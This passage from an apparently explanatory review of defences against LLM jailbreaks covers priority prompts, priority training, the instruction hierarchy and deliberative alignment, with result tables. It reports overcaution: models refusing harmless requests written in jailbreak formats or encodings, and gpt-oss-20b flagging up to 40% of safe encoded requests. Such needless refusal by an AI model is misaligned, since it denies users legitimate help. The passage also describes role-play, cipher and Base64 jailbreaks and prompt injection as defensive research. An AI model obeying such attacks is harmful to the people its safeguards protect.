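| Altered text with added instructions | 26.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| All 50 prompts | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |

A prompt cannot add examples to a model's safety training, so GPT-4 must already have been able to connect most of these altered requests with refusal. This is evidence against the idea that its safety training did not extend to them at all.

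The results are weaker evidence about priorities, because the reminder prevented most of the harmful answers to altered text without stating any priorities. Both defences are also instructions, so they rely on the same tendency to obey that the jailbreaks exploit. In the log-odds formula, making refusal the more obedient reply raises the reference-and-helpfulness term but need not change the safety term. The classifier that judged the replies may also have missed harm written in Base64, in which case the true rates of harmful answers would be higher.

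Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the written analysis in a further test on ChatGPT. The rate of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 25.0% for prompts with a single role, but fell from 2.5% to zero for altered text. The analysis therefore helped that model against role-play but was unnecessary against altered text.

More capable models benefited more from the safety-first prompt. The prompt reduced the overall rate of harmful answers from 57.8% to 35.0% in Vicuna-7B, and from 68.2% to 19.2% in the larger Vicuna-33B. This fits safety-capability parity, since the same skill lets a model follow both a complicated jailbreak and a defence.

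### Training on priorities

For the trained version, Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 2 on 10,000 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones placed inside jailbreak prompts, most of which used role-play. Each harmful request appeared twice, once with an instruction to put safety first and a refusal as the target answer, and once with an instruction to put helpfulness first and a harmful answer as the target. Every answer came after a written analysis of the request and the stated priority. In testing, the researchers always gave the models the safety-first instruction.

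The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers. "Ordinary refusals" means the same kind of harmful requests paired with refusals, without priorities or analysis.

| Type of jailbreak | No safety data | Ordinary refusals | Full method | Without analysis | Without helpfulness-first examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single role | 92.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
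| Restricted wording or a harmless-looking format | 65.6% | 48.8% | 13.1% | 48.8% | 11.9% |
| Altered text | 20.0% | 12.5% | 3.8% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| All 50 prompts | 71.0% | 20.3% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 8.0% |

The column for ordinary refusals shows the same pattern as Claude v1.3, but in a controlled experiment. Training on refusal examples built mainly on role-play greatly reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts but had much less effect on restricted-wording prompts. Which prompts the training covers therefore matters even for plain-English prompts that rely mainly on pressure from instructions.

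The full method worked much better on the less familiar prompts, as the competing-objectives view predicts. Most of that advantage disappeared without the written analysis. Harmful answers under restricted wording returned to 48.8%, the same rate as with ordinary refusal training, and the rate for altered text rose almost to its earlier level. Removing the helpfulness-first examples, meant to teach the model what a priority is, made much less difference.

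The model's reasoning about the request therefore seems to have mattered more than the contrast between priorities. The researchers did not test written analysis without a stated priority, so their results cannot show whether the priority was needed. A remedy can succeed without correcting the original cause, so the method's success does not by itself confirm their account of why jailbreaks work, as they conclude it does.

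The figures for altered text are also weak evidence about ciphers. They come from 80 tests, so the difference between 3.8% and 11.3% is only three harmful answers against nine. Prompts that combined altered text with instructions never succeeded, even on the version of Llama 2 trained without safety data, so the model probably could not follow Base64 well. Missing vowels and similar changes may account for most of the harmful answers.

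### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers can also set priorities by teaching a model whose instructions count most. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from websites and tools. Their main concern was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email.

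Training taught the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it agreed with a higher-ranked one. When the two conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not sensibly continue. Jailbreaks were deliberately left out of the training data, but robustness to them still rose by more than 30% compared with a version that had similar training without the hierarchy examples.

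The competing-objectives view predicts this kind of transfer, since the model resisted a type of prompt absent from the new data. According to the paper's appendix, however, the researchers placed the jailbreaks in the system prompt, the highest-ranked position. A model that applied the hierarchy strictly should have been more likely to obey them there. The training may instead have made the model more likely to resist any text meant to override its usual behaviour.

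The evaluation counted refusals as successes, but the model also refused more harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts. Some of the apparent gain may therefore reflect a tendency to refuse prompts in that format, as with Claude v1.3 and the unicorn question. Wallace and colleagues expected little effect on typical use because they had designed the test of harmless requests to provoke mistakes.

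"The Instruction Hierarchy" includes no separate test of encoded requests, and the hierarchy offers no obvious defense against many of them. In the Base64 prompts that Wei and colleagues used, the request and the instructions both came from the user, so they had the same rank. CipherChat put its template in the system prompt, which the hierarchy ranks highest. A ranking helps in these cases only if the developer's safety rules rank above the system prompt.

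*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels, including platform safety rules, and gives more weight to violations near the top during training. This version is also mainly a defence against prompt injection.

### Reasoning about the request

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment with its o-series models in 2024. It attributes many failures instead to earlier models having to answer instantly and infer safety rules from examples, without ever seeing the rules.

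OpenAI begins with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and has a model reason about a request and answer it. It then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learns to recall the policy. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the policies scores the answers.

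o1 decoded the ROT13 request and refused it, although the prompt told it to complete the request in plain text without printing the decoded message. Decoding let o1 apply the policy to ordinary English, and it then decided that the policy took precedence over the instruction. The same few lines of reasoning dealt with both the unfamiliar format and the pressure from the instructions, so we cannot tell from the refusal which of the two had been the problem.

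OpenAI reports in its announcement that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. In the o1 system card, it credits deliberative alignment with the model's resistance to known jailbreaks. The announcement gives no separate rate for encoded requests. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the safety training, because o1 was more capable and spent longer on each answer.

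Other researchers have found that training models to reason about safety helps with unfamiliar jailbreaks. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* describes a similar method, in which a model reasons from written guidelines and then learns to reason the same way without them. It reports much better generalization than training on refusal examples alone.

However, reasoning does not remove the weakness completely. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) applied a version of deliberative alignment to six small open models, using reasoning written by other models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning about the request. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had initially produced an unsafe answer produced safe answers more than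 half the time.

The trained model's internal activations on the unsafe answers were also closer to those of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore selected, from each set of eight answers, the one whose activations were least like the earlier model's. On average, this reduced successful attacks by 28% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet that includes many role-play prompts, and by 35% on StrongREJECT. It also lowered scores on mathematics by about 8% and on general knowledge by about 11%.

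In the log-odds formula, π_ref represents the model's earlier behavior. Competing objectives can explain why that behavior sometimes persists after safety training, but a gap in the training's coverage would have the same effect, because the model should also behave as it did before on inputs the training didn't reach.

Results from newer models are also mixed. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b both reason before they answer, but in the study by Handa and colleagues, only GPT-5 reliably avoided unsafe replies to ROT13 requests. Reasoning first is evidently not enough by itself to prevent them, though the two models differ in many other ways.

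### The cost in harmless requests

Developers can make any safety training look successful on harmful requests by teaching the model to refuse more. They usually include harmless examples to prevent needless refusals. For example, *SafeKey* (2025) describes a training set of 1,000 harmful requests with safety reasoning and 915 harmless ones. Tülu 3's results suggest that harmless examples in plain text also reduce needless refusals in disguised text, but only partly, since the final model still refused 48% of harmless requests written in lookalike letters.

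For most of the other remedies, nobody has published the corresponding figure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the quality of answers to ordinary questions instead of counting refusals. With the safety-first prompt, GPT-4's win rate against an older model stayed at 98% on one set of questions and fell from 96.3% to 92.5% on another. Vicuna-7B's fell from 72.5% to 50.0% on the second set. OpenAI measured o1's needless refusals with XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues found no mention of encodings or ciphers in the paper that introduced XSTest, so we can infer little from o1's good score about how it treats harmless encoded requests.

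Handa and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful requests to be safe while keeping the alarming words, and then encoded them. According to Zhang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b wrongly treated up to 40% of these as unsafe, depending on the cipher. The automated judge sometimes misread nuanced replies, so the true rate may be lower. The same model also often answered encoded harmful requests, so its needless refusals were not simply a side effect of strong protection.

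How much such refusals matter depends on the encoding. Few people have an innocent reason to write to a chatbot in Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so a developer might accept refusing nearly all such messages. But programmers use Base64 every day to store and send data, so a model that refused every Base64 message would fail at ordinary work.
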